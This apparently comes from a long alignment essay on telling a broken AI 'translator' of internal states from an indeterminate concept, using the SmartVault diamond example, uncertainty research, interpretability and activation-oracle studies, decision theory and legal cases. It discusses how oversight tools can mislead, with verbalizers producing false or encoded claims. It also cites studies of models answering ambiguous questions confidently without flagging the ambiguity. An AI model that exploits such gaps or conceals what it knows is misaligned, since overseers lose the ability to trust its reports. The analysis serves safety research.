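Machine learning researchers call uncertainty from a model's ignorance epistemic, and uncertainty from spread in the correct answers aleatoric. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin is fair has epistemic uncertainty, which more tosses would reduce. Someone who knows it is fair still has aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss. The distinction is old in probability theory and became popular in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. When researchers compare several translators, they usually treat disagreement between them as epistemic and the average uncertainty within each as aleatoric.

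To check the aleatoric part, researchers need to know how much the correct answers vary. As a substitute, they use the spread of human labels in CIFAR-10H, a dataset Peterson and colleagues released in 2019 with labels from many people for each of a set of small photographs. If 30 of 50 people call a photograph a cat and 20 call it a dog, the entropy of their labels is 0.97 bits. Most of this spread comes from missing information, since the animal was either a cat or a dog, but researchers treat it as spread that no amount of training could remove.

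Mukhoti and colleagues tried to separate ambiguous handwritten digits from unfamiliar images. A network that has seen only digits can be undecided about both a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, which is ambiguous, and a picture of a shoe, which is unfamiliar. They used the entropy of the network's answer to indicate ambiguity, and the density of training examples around the image in the network's internal features to indicate familiarity. This density is much higher for the scrawl than for the shoe.

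This works for digits because the network was trained on many ambiguous ones. In the vault, the rebuilt diamond is unfamiliar as well as indeterminate, and a theft by a new method is also unfamiliar. A measure of familiarity would flag both, so the owner couldn't tell from it which had happened.

### Two estimates that rise together

In a larger test, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each photograph, so the entropy formula can split the uncertainty into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The researchers ranked the photographs by each part and measured the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

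On ImageNet, the correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. So when one estimate was high, the other nearly always was too, and someone using them to choose between "broken translation" and "indeterminate concept" would usually get both diagnoses or neither.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because photographs that confuse people are also rarer in the training data, and models learn less about rare things. Using a second formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's answer and the Mahalanobis estimate, which measures how far a photograph's internal features lie from those of the training categories. Like the digits experiment, this pairing uses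 a separate measure for each kind of uncertainty.

The better pair also has weaknesses. The Mahalanobis method was best at recognising corrupted photographs, but it had been trained on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions became one step stronger. The method Mukhoti and colleagues had proposed came last on this task. Given a clean photograph and a corrupted one, it gave the corrupted one the higher uncertainty score only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly every method's estimates of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with disagreement among human labellers.

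The experiments covered two collections of photographs and networks fully trained on plenty of data. The ranking of methods changed substantially between the two collections on nine of the thirteen tasks. A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty in one setting may therefore fail to do so in another, such as a vault, which has little in common with either collection.

### What counts as reducible

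Inconsistent definitions are part of the problem. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the literature uses each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the spread in the training data, the spread in the data used to evaluate the model, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite training data, or the average uncertainty within the model's current candidate predictions. These quantities generally differ, though they can coincide.

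A coin shows how far apart the last two can be. Suppose a model has seen no tosses and considers every probability of heads, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Its prediction for the first toss is 50–50, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The usual formula averages the entropy over all the possible coins:

∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

The formula labels these 0.72 bits aleatoric and the other 0.28 epistemic. Enough tosses will remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The formula gives the same split in both cases because it measures the reduction expected under the model's current probabilities, not the actual reduction.

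Bickford Smith and colleagues add that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the model will receive. More episodes of ordinary nights and thefts wouldn't end the translators' disagreement about the rebuilt diamond. A few hundred episodes in which labellers had marked rebuilt diamonds as the original soon would, but the labellers would only have chosen one way to make the concept precise. Disagreement that disappears with more labels can therefore come from either a broken translation or an indeterminate concept.

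Their own proposal starts from a decision and a loss ℓ(a, z) that depends on the action a and the true value z. A model's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss of any available action, computed from the model's predictions. Different decisions call for different measures, so the choice of measure is less arbitrary. They also insist on checking predictions against an outside reference, because a model's uncertainty alone doesn't show whether to trust it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a later reply, builds that reference into the measure of risk. Neither approach supplies a reference for the rebuilt diamond, where z has no true value.

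### Questions with several right answers

Language models raise the problem more directly because people ask them questions in ordinary words. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard uncertainty methods can detect a model's ignorance when a question has several valid answers. One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, where both Elsa and Anna are correct.

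They needed to know how a fully informed model would divide its answers, so they counted how often English Wikipedia states each fact. Elsa appeared 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives a target of 67% and 33%. They define a model's ignorance as the distance between this target p* and the model's own probabilities p:

ignorance = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y) / p(y)]

A model that splits its answers evenly between Elsa and Anna is then off by only 0.09 bits, although it looks very uncertain. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time looks confident but is off by 1.27 bits.

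They scored each method by how often it gave the higher uncertainty to whichever question in a pair the model was more ignorant about. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges below cover six versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Questions with one answer | 468 questions with several answers | 2,553 ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning among one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
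| Simple classifier on the model's internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement between models, the language-model counterpart of comparing translators, was consistently good at measuring ignorance on questions with one answer, but no better than guessing on the first set of questions with several. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods gave higher uncertainty where the model was less ignorant. A researcher would therefore need to know how ambiguous a question was before interpreting the result, but that is what they were hoping to learn.

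A better formula can't fix this if it uses only the model's answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that any set of answer probabilities is compatible with both no ignorance and a lot of it. For example, suppose a model gives three answers a probability of one third each. Its ignorance is zero if all three are equally good, and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if only one is right. The same applies to an average over several models. If three models each give a different answer probability 1, they disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if the three answers are equally good.

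These results are strong evidence against diagnosing the rebuilt diamond from the translators' answers alone, but weaker evidence about what an ideal translator should do. The test penalises a model that always answers "Elsa", even though that answer would satisfy anyone who asked the question. How often Wikipedia mentions an answer doesn't measure how acceptable it is, and an indeterminate concept may have no correct proportions for a model to match. The proof also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, so the only evidence here about those methods comes from the experiment, which used fairly small models.

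### How many translations fit one network

Looking inside a network helps only if its internal workings narrow down the possible translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exactly one of A and B is true". A network can do this in several ways. One is to check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B without A.

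They first started from the network and looked for parts that could do the whole job alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each in terms of logical steps. They then started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could correspond to each algorithm's steps. They found 159 that passed every intervention test. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the tests perfectly supported both yes and no as answers to whether the network works out if A and B are both true.

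Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the second search. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four tasks. This gives some hope for large models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' share of the task.

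They suggest that having several explanations may be harmless if all of them predict the network's behaviour. This is right for someone who only wants the output, just as there is no need to choose between Quine's rival translation manuals when both give the same answers. But someone using a translator wants an intermediate fact, such as whether the diamond is there, and explanations that predict the same behaviour can disagree about it.

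This weakens one of the better signs of an indeterminate concept, which is that two translators both pass the intervention tests and still disagree about the rebuilt diamond. They may disagree because the owner's words have two readings, or because the tests don't rule out a spurious reading of the network.

The choice of translator also matters. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted functions can match nearly any network to any algorithm, assuming among other things that the network solves the task and that different inputs leave it in different internal states. The theorem shows that a matching function exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

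Their experiments suggest that a spurious translation can be easy to learn. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned to complete these sentences correctly. Flexible functions still matched them to an algorithm that does, even on examples held out of the training. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to expose a spurious translation.

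The amount of flexibility needed was more informative. For a model with 410 million parameters, an elaborate function gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Simpler functions succeeded only later, and linear ones came close only once the model was fully trained. So a simple translation that works is better evidence than a complicated one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and some concepts seem to have no linear representation in a network.

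### Reading internal states in words

Newer tools describe a model's internal states in ordinary language, without requiring a choice of algorithm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first turns an internal state, a long list of numbers, into a short text. The second reconstructs the numbers from the text alone, and both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. After training, the tools recover between 60% and 80% of the variation in the numbers.

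The texts have some causal connection to what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the tool's text indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's internal state in the direction of the difference between them. This changed the ending as intended about half the time.

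The texts also contain made-up claims. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme, and that claims repeated at neighbouring points in the passage are more likely to be true. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, 64% of the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about the theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were.

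This pattern of errors is less of a problem for an investigator looking for leads than for the owner of a vault. The theme "a diamond in a guarded room" is correct after an ordinary night, a theft or a rebuilding. These nights differ in details, such as what was on the pedestal at 3 a.m.

Recovering the numbers well doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The independent test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training normally begins with Claude guessing what the model might be thinking about, but the testers had Claude write false descriptions instead. After training, 99.3% of the claims from the tool trained this way were implausible, yet it recovered 68% of the variation, against 70% for a tool trained in the usual way. The usual tool was also unreliable. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% before the main stage of training.

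The testers suggest that a few true fragments, especially the last word of the passage, may carry most of the information, or that the false claims work as a kind of code. Either way, the text varies with the internal state, as a good translation should, but it will mislead anyone who takes it literally. The experiment used an old model and a fifth of the training documents used in Anthropic's version, so the exact rates may not apply to better tools.

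Activation oracles, a related kind of tool, are language models that answer questions about another model's internal states. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked oracles about the gist and details of short texts that another model had processed. The oracle answered at least 99.9% of the questions, but its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for one model and 0.50 for another. A tool that answers nearly every question at this level of accuracy gives its user no sign of where its validity region ends.

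Zhao and colleagues propose reconstructing the original text without seeing the question, then having a separate model answer from the reconstruction. This raised the best scores to 0.62 and 0.64 and left about a tenth of the questions unanswered. A person can also read the reconstruction to check whether an answer has any basis in it. But about a third of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases. On clinical summaries, which were unlike the training texts, the method produced invented patient names far less often than tools trained to answer questions directly.

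Oracles can sometimes answer unfamiliar questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle scored between 84% and 93% on three tasks left out of its training, where guessing would score 50%. The paper also tested descriptions of models that researchers had each altered to favour a particular word. For one family of models, 40% of the descriptions mentioned "book" when the word was something else. Oracles can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an internal state and whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a theft, that is therefore poor evidence that the model's internal state contains no trace of one.

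An oracle could still be useful if investigators could tell when it was guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested ways to tell, using models trained to hold a secret word. None of the four oracles gave a useful signal when asked to state its confidence as a number. If the investigator could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often twenty separate answers agreed.

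Each secret word was a definite fact, so repeated answers could converge on it. With an indeterminate concept, measuring agreement between samples has the problem that Tomov and colleagues found, since varied answers may reflect either the oracle's ignorance or the question's ambiguity. Scoring a list looks more promising because the list could contain the same sharpened claims that a panel would judge, but this only works if someone has thought of the relevant claims.

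### Whether models notice that a question has no answer

Another approach is to ask the model whether the question has an answer. According to *AbstentionBench* (2025), a model given an ambiguous question should say that it has several readings, and may then answer each one. For the rebuilt diamond, the model could give the answer under each reading and let the owner choose between them.

Models rarely respond like this even when the ambiguity is ordinary. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions but typically answer them anyway. Usually, more than 95% of responses contained an answer, and between 80% and 95% contained nothing else. Claude models were the most likely to ask what the user meant, but even they asked less often when given relevant background passages. If the same effect occurs in the vault case, giving a model the full log of the night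 could make it less likely to mention that the log doesn't settle the question.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at questions that leave out what they refer to. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) began by stating an assumption or pointing out the missing context. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A user couldn't tell from the tone of an answer whether the model had guessed what the question was about.

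In these experiments, somebody usually knows what the question means. For example, a user who left out a name can supply it. But the owner of the rebuilt diamond may never have decided what "the same diamond" means in such a case, so asking for clarification might not help. A model that learned to ask more often would handle incomplete questions better but might still not recognise an indeterminate concept.

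*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) sounds more relevant. The index combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The largest compares models' ratings of 1,461 philosophical and strategic arguments with ratings by human researchers. Another checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it considers "A" at least as likely as "A and B". The last has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

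None of the three tests measures whether a question has a definite answer. Judging arguments is relevant, because a case for indeterminacy depends on whether the arguments for two sharpenings are equally good. Consistency is less relevant, because a model can be consistent by always applying either the same-atoms sharpening or the unbroken-existence one. The decision theory test comes closest to doing so. Cooper and colleagues wrote another 130 questions about models' attitudes to decision theory and left them out of the score, but people, not the models, decided which questions belonged in which group.

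## What each diagnosis signals and when it is worth having

Telling a broken translation from an indeterminate concept takes several tests, and experiments so far give little reason to trust those tests on trained systems. A simpler detector would give the same warning for both problems, "don't rely on this answer", and the planner would have to find another plan. Whether the fuller diagnosis is worth the extra work depends on what people would do differently if they had it.

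### What each result tells the owner

Suppose a detector flags the question of whether the owner's diamond is on the pedestal. If the translation is broken, the question has an answer that the owner doesn't know, and the diamond could be gone even though everything looks normal on camera. The owner needs a better translator and should halt the plan if nobody can build one in time.

A broken translation also casts doubt on other answers. A translator that tracks the footage may be wrong about the guard and the fire alarm as well as the diamond, so one confirmed failure is a reason to recheck all its answers in similar states. An indeterminate concept doesn't cast this doubt, because the AI can still be right that the rebuilt stone weighs one carat even if nobody can say whether it is "the same diamond".

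More data helps with a broken translation but not with an indeterminate concept. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) illustrates the difference with two versions of a story about a promise. You talked to Mary at a party about voting for her in an election, and have since learned that her rival has better policies. In the first version, you can't remember whether you promised her your vote. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. Asking another guest could help in the first version, but in the second the guest could only tell you what you already know.

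The owner of the rebuilt diamond is in the second position. They can decide what "the same diamond" will mean, avoid plans that raise the question, or ask a more precise question. The last is often easiest, because people usually have a reason for asking the original question. An owner who wants to sell the stone needs to know whether a buyer would pay as much for it, and one who keeps it as an heirloom may care whether it has existed without a break, and both of those questions have answers.

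When a concept is empty, the useful response is to ask what the person wanted it for. Suppose tools keep moving around in a vault, and the night guard asks whether the ghost is in there again. "No" is correct but doesn't help the guard. Neither a better translator nor a stricter definition of "ghost" would explain the moving tools, so someone has to find out what is moving them.

### The two misdiagnoses

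Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, and the detector wrongly reports that "the same diamond" is unclear in this state. The owner and the insurer then agree that a stone of the same shape in the same place will count as the same diamond. The fake is not the same diamond, so they have settled by agreement a question that already had a true answer.

The mistake tends to persist because the two have no reason to keep investigating once they have agreed on a definition. If researchers add the agreement to the training data, the next translator will learn to answer "yes" after such swaps. The diagnosis also suits anyone who wants to avoid further investigation, such as a company whose AI has lost the diamond and would much rather discuss the meaning of "same" than have anyone search for the thief.

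The opposite mistake is to treat the rebuilt diamond as a problem with the translator. Researchers install more sensors, label more nights and train more translators, but the new sensors only confirm what the log of atoms already contained. No result would count as finding the answer, so researchers can spend their whole budget looking for it.

It may also appear to succeed, once the translators have learned to agree by copying the labellers' habits. Everyone then records the fault as fixed, and the owners who use the system don't know that anyone has chosen what "the same diamond" means for them. This may do little harm with diamonds, but if the concept is "the same person", a labelling habit could determine who inherits a house.

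### What a diagnosis is worth

An example with invented costs shows how these mistakes affect how much a diagnosis is worth. Suppose a flagged state involves a broken translation with probability 0.7 and an indeterminate concept with probability 0.3. Repairing the translator costs 10, plus 40 in wasted work if the concept was indeterminate. Asking people to decide costs 8, plus 60 if the translation was broken, because the theft goes undiscovered.

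| Response | Cost if the translation is broken | Cost if the concept is indeterminate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 10 | 50 | 22 |
| Always ask people to decide | 68 | 8 | 50 |
| Diagnose perfectly, then respond | 10 | 8 | 9.4, plus the diagnosis |
| Avoid the state | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If we ignore avoidance for now, the best policy without a diagnosis is to repair every time, with an average loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22. A perfect diagnosis reduces this to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so it is worth up to 12.6.

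An imperfect diagnosis is worth much less. Suppose a test gives the right result 80% of the time, whichever fault is present. Following it costs 20.04 on average:

0.56 × 10 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.06 × 50 = 20.04

The four terms cover broken translations that the test identifies correctly or misses, and indeterminate concepts that it identifies correctly or misses. The test reduces the expected loss by only 1.96, mainly because the 14% of cases in which it misses a broken translation add so much to that loss. If its accuracy falls below about 76%, it has no value, because repairing is then the better choice even when the result is "indeterminate concept". Many of the methods researchers have tried on questions with several right answers do little better than guessing, so they are not worth using with these losses.

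The diagnosis is also worth less when people already have a good idea of what is wrong. If 95% of flagged states involve broken translations, always repairing costs 12 on average, and a perfect diagnosis saves only 2.1 of that. With the costs above, the diagnosis is most valuable when the chance of a broken translation is 0.42, because repairing and asking then cost the same on average.

The extra 40 for a misguided repair is also questionable, because it assumes that researchers keep looking for an answer long after they have all the facts. Suppose they agree in advance to stop once the translator can describe the night's physical events accurately, and that this reduces the wasted work to 10. Always repairing then takes 13, and a perfect diagnosis is worth only 3.6, because much of its original value came from helping researchers know when to stop.

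This favours repairing first in most cases. An informed panel needs an accurate description before it can decide, so some of the repair work is useful even if the concept turns out to be indeterminate. Repairing first is also right for states that have both faults, which the table leaves out, because the owner has to repair the translator and then decide, for a total of 18.

### Avoiding the state

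If the planner can avoid the state at a cost of 5, even a free and perfect diagnosis wouldn't change the best choice, because avoidance costs less than either remedy does when it is the right one. The vault's owner would choose a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal all night, and would lose nothing by never learning what was wrong with the other plan. This is a good argument for a detector that flags both problems without distinguishing them, especially since an ambiguous answer can itself be a warning sign.

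One might accept a similar moral principle, that if it would be wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk it. Williams mentions a possible extension to indeterminacy, which would forbid bringing about a state unless the bad outcome definitely doesn't occur in it. Someone who accepted the extension would avoid both the possible theft and the rebuilt diamond, without needing to know which was which.

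But the losses from avoidance add up if the same problem keeps coming up. Avoiding five states loses 25 in total, more than the 22 lost by always repairing, and a single repair or decision might cover all five. Even for one state, avoidance could lose 15 instead of 5, in which case a perfect diagnosis is worth 5.6. A planner that avoided every unclear state would also give up some very good ones. When people defined death as the stopping of the heart, such a planner would have avoided open-heart surgery.

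Sometimes the state already exists. Suppose the teletransporter has sent one traveller's record to both Mars and Venus, and two people now claim the same bank account, house and marriage. The bank can't avoid the question, because freezing the account until somebody finds the answer would in practice deny both claims.

The distinction matters here. The AI may have reported that the two people match the traveller equally well even though the transmission to Venus was corrupted and the person there has mostly false memories. In that case the translation is broken, and correcting it might settle who should have the account. If the report is accurate, a more detailed scan won't help and people need a rule. They may be able to make one without deciding who the traveller is, for example by dividing the money, making both people responsible for the traveller's debts and letting the traveller's spouse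 decide about the marriage.

### Choosing when there is nothing to find out

The diagnosis may also matter when there is no time to repair the translation or consult anyone. In J. Robert G. Williams's account of decisions under indeterminacy, people choose one reading arbitrarily and then keep to it. On this account, ignorance and indeterminacy call for different choices even when the possible outcomes are the same.

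The main example involves a machine called the Cabinet, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen invented. Alpha goes in, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about what happens to Alpha. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers an investment that costs about 100 dollars now and will pay Omega thousands. The alternative is to spend the money on a last party. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

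| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, Alpha could average the outcomes in each row. Investing would average 0 and the party −40, so Alpha should invest. When survival is indeterminate, there are no probabilities for weighting the outcomes, and Alpha may do either.

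Alpha then has to stick to the same reading. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker offers half the money back to cancel the deal. Someone who expects not to be Omega would accept. But Alpha would then have lost 50 dollars and could afford only a mediocre party. That outcome is worth +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if not, which is worse on both readings than the full party would have been. So an AI that handles many related decisions needs to record which reading it used the first time.

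Under the model, Alpha may also choose arbitrarily but shouldn't let a coin decide. Even if the broker pays Alpha a little extra to toss the coin, tossing it scores +56 on one reading and −94 on the other, and each reading has an option that scores higher. Williams finds this bias towards deciding for oneself intriguing and puzzling.

The most practical consequence concerns compromise. Williams describes a patient on the borderline between life and death, whose doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. With some invented values for the benefit minus the cost:

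| Treatment | If the patient is alive | If the patient is dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and expensive | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Mediocre and cheap | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors who don't know whether the patient is alive should choose the mediocre treatment as a hedge. If they know all the facts and it is still indeterminate whether the patient is alive, they can't hedge under Williams's model, because the mediocre treatment isn't best on either reading. They must choose between the excellent treatment and none. Armstrong's conservative mix would result in a compromise in both situations, and an epistemicist would average in both.

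I find the ban on compromise hard to accept as a general rule, and Williams doesn't quite present it as one. Williams aims to show how choosing arbitrarily could be rational, not to prove that it is the right response, and is wary of applying the model to every kind of indeterminacy. The ban also depends on what people value. If the bank cares only about paying the true traveller, then on each reading one claimant should get everything, so neither supports a split. If it also cares about treating two equally placed people fairly, an even split may be best on both readings, in which case the model allows it.

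Even so, a single warning can leave out something a decision-maker needs. In the patient's case, a doctor who is told only "don't rely on this answer" can't tell whether it makes sense to assign even odds.

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, extends the model to choices between conflicting values. *Indeterminate Oughts* gives the example of someone torn between donating a bag of goods to a homeless charity and donating it to an arts charity. If the two options seemed exactly equal in expected value, adding a penny to one of them would settle the choice. But the philosopher Ruth Chang has pointed out that people in this position are just as torn after the penny is added. The bank could try a similar test by supposing that one traveller's claim is slightly stronger. If the decision is still as hard as before, the difficulty probably doesn't come from exactly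 even odds.

### Vehicles in the park

Courts face this problem whenever they have to apply an old rule to a case that its writers never considered. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, the facts don't determine whether the rule applies, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

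Hart describes legal versions of both misdiagnoses. In one, a judge doesn't see, or pretends not to see, that the word leaves a choice open. The judge might notice that ordinary vehicles travel on land, carry people and propel themselves, and treat those features as the definition. That definition would ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the effect on the park. A translator makes much the same mistake when it extends a labelling habit to the rebuilt diamond.

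The other mistake is to treat every legal question as part of the penumbra. Then nothing is clearly within a rule, and judges can reconsider any case in light of social policy. The owner and the insurer make this mistake when they negotiate over what to call a fake.

Hart would not have wanted judges to choose as arbitrarily as Alpha does. A judge who ignores the consequences of an interpretation, Hart says, might as well toss a penny. A decision in the penumbra can be rational without following logically from the rule, because the judge can consider what the rule ought to achieve. Williams thinks arbitrary choice is a very good model of indeterminacy in law, but it seems to fit only cases where such reasons run out.

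The American legal scholar Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that a word's ordinary meaning could settle even the clear cases. In one of his examples, some patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but the law was presumably meant to stop people like the other man.

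Fuller's examples show that agreement among sharpenings isn't always enough for a detector. Every sharpening of "asleep" applies to the passenger, so the word is determinate there, but a judge can't decide whom to fine from that alone. It also helps to know what a question is for, even when its words are clear.

Fuller's approach leaves judges less freedom than Hart's. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart's judges use discretion in the penumbra, more or less as legislators would, while Fuller's judges look for the rule's purpose. Hart thought it dangerous to describe such decisions as drawing out something already latent in the rule. He preferred to say that the law was incomplete and the judge had to choose, which makes it easier to see who made the choice.

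Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a real case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A lower court had sentenced a man to three years in prison for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, under a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles between states. The law listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, accepted that "vehicle" can cover aircraft but said that in everyday speech it suggests something that moves on land. He argued that people deserve fair warning of what is criminal, and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by guessing what the legislature would have said if it had thought of aeroplanes.

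Fair warning is a reason to favor one answer by default in unclear cases, and people can adopt that default before they know which cases will arise. An owner could likewise tell the SmartVault to treat the diamond as lost unless it is clearly the original. This would reduce the work of asking people, since they would have answered in advance. It would suit an owner better than an insurer, so the two would have to agree on the default.

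In Britain, the House of Lords leaned the other way in a case about cloning. A 1990 law let a public authority license research on embryos, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later developed a cloning method that uses unfertilised eggs, and a campaign group, the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the authority had no power to license it. In 2001 a High Court judge agreed, holding that a clone isn't an embryo under the law because no fertilisation has taken place, according to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2002, and so did the House of Lords in 2003. *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* reports that the Lords looked to the law's purpose and held that it covered cloned embryos.

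Knowing more embryology wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because the judges already knew how the embryos were made. But the choice had serious consequences. *Cell phoney*, an article on the case in a medical ethics journal, points out that if the Act didn't apply, nobody would be regulating the creation and use of these embryos. It adds that the legal question drew the courts into fundamental ethical dilemmas. The judges had to give their reasons in public, and the losing side could appeal. If a translator had begun counting cloned embryos as embryos, the campaigners might not have known there was a decision to challenge.
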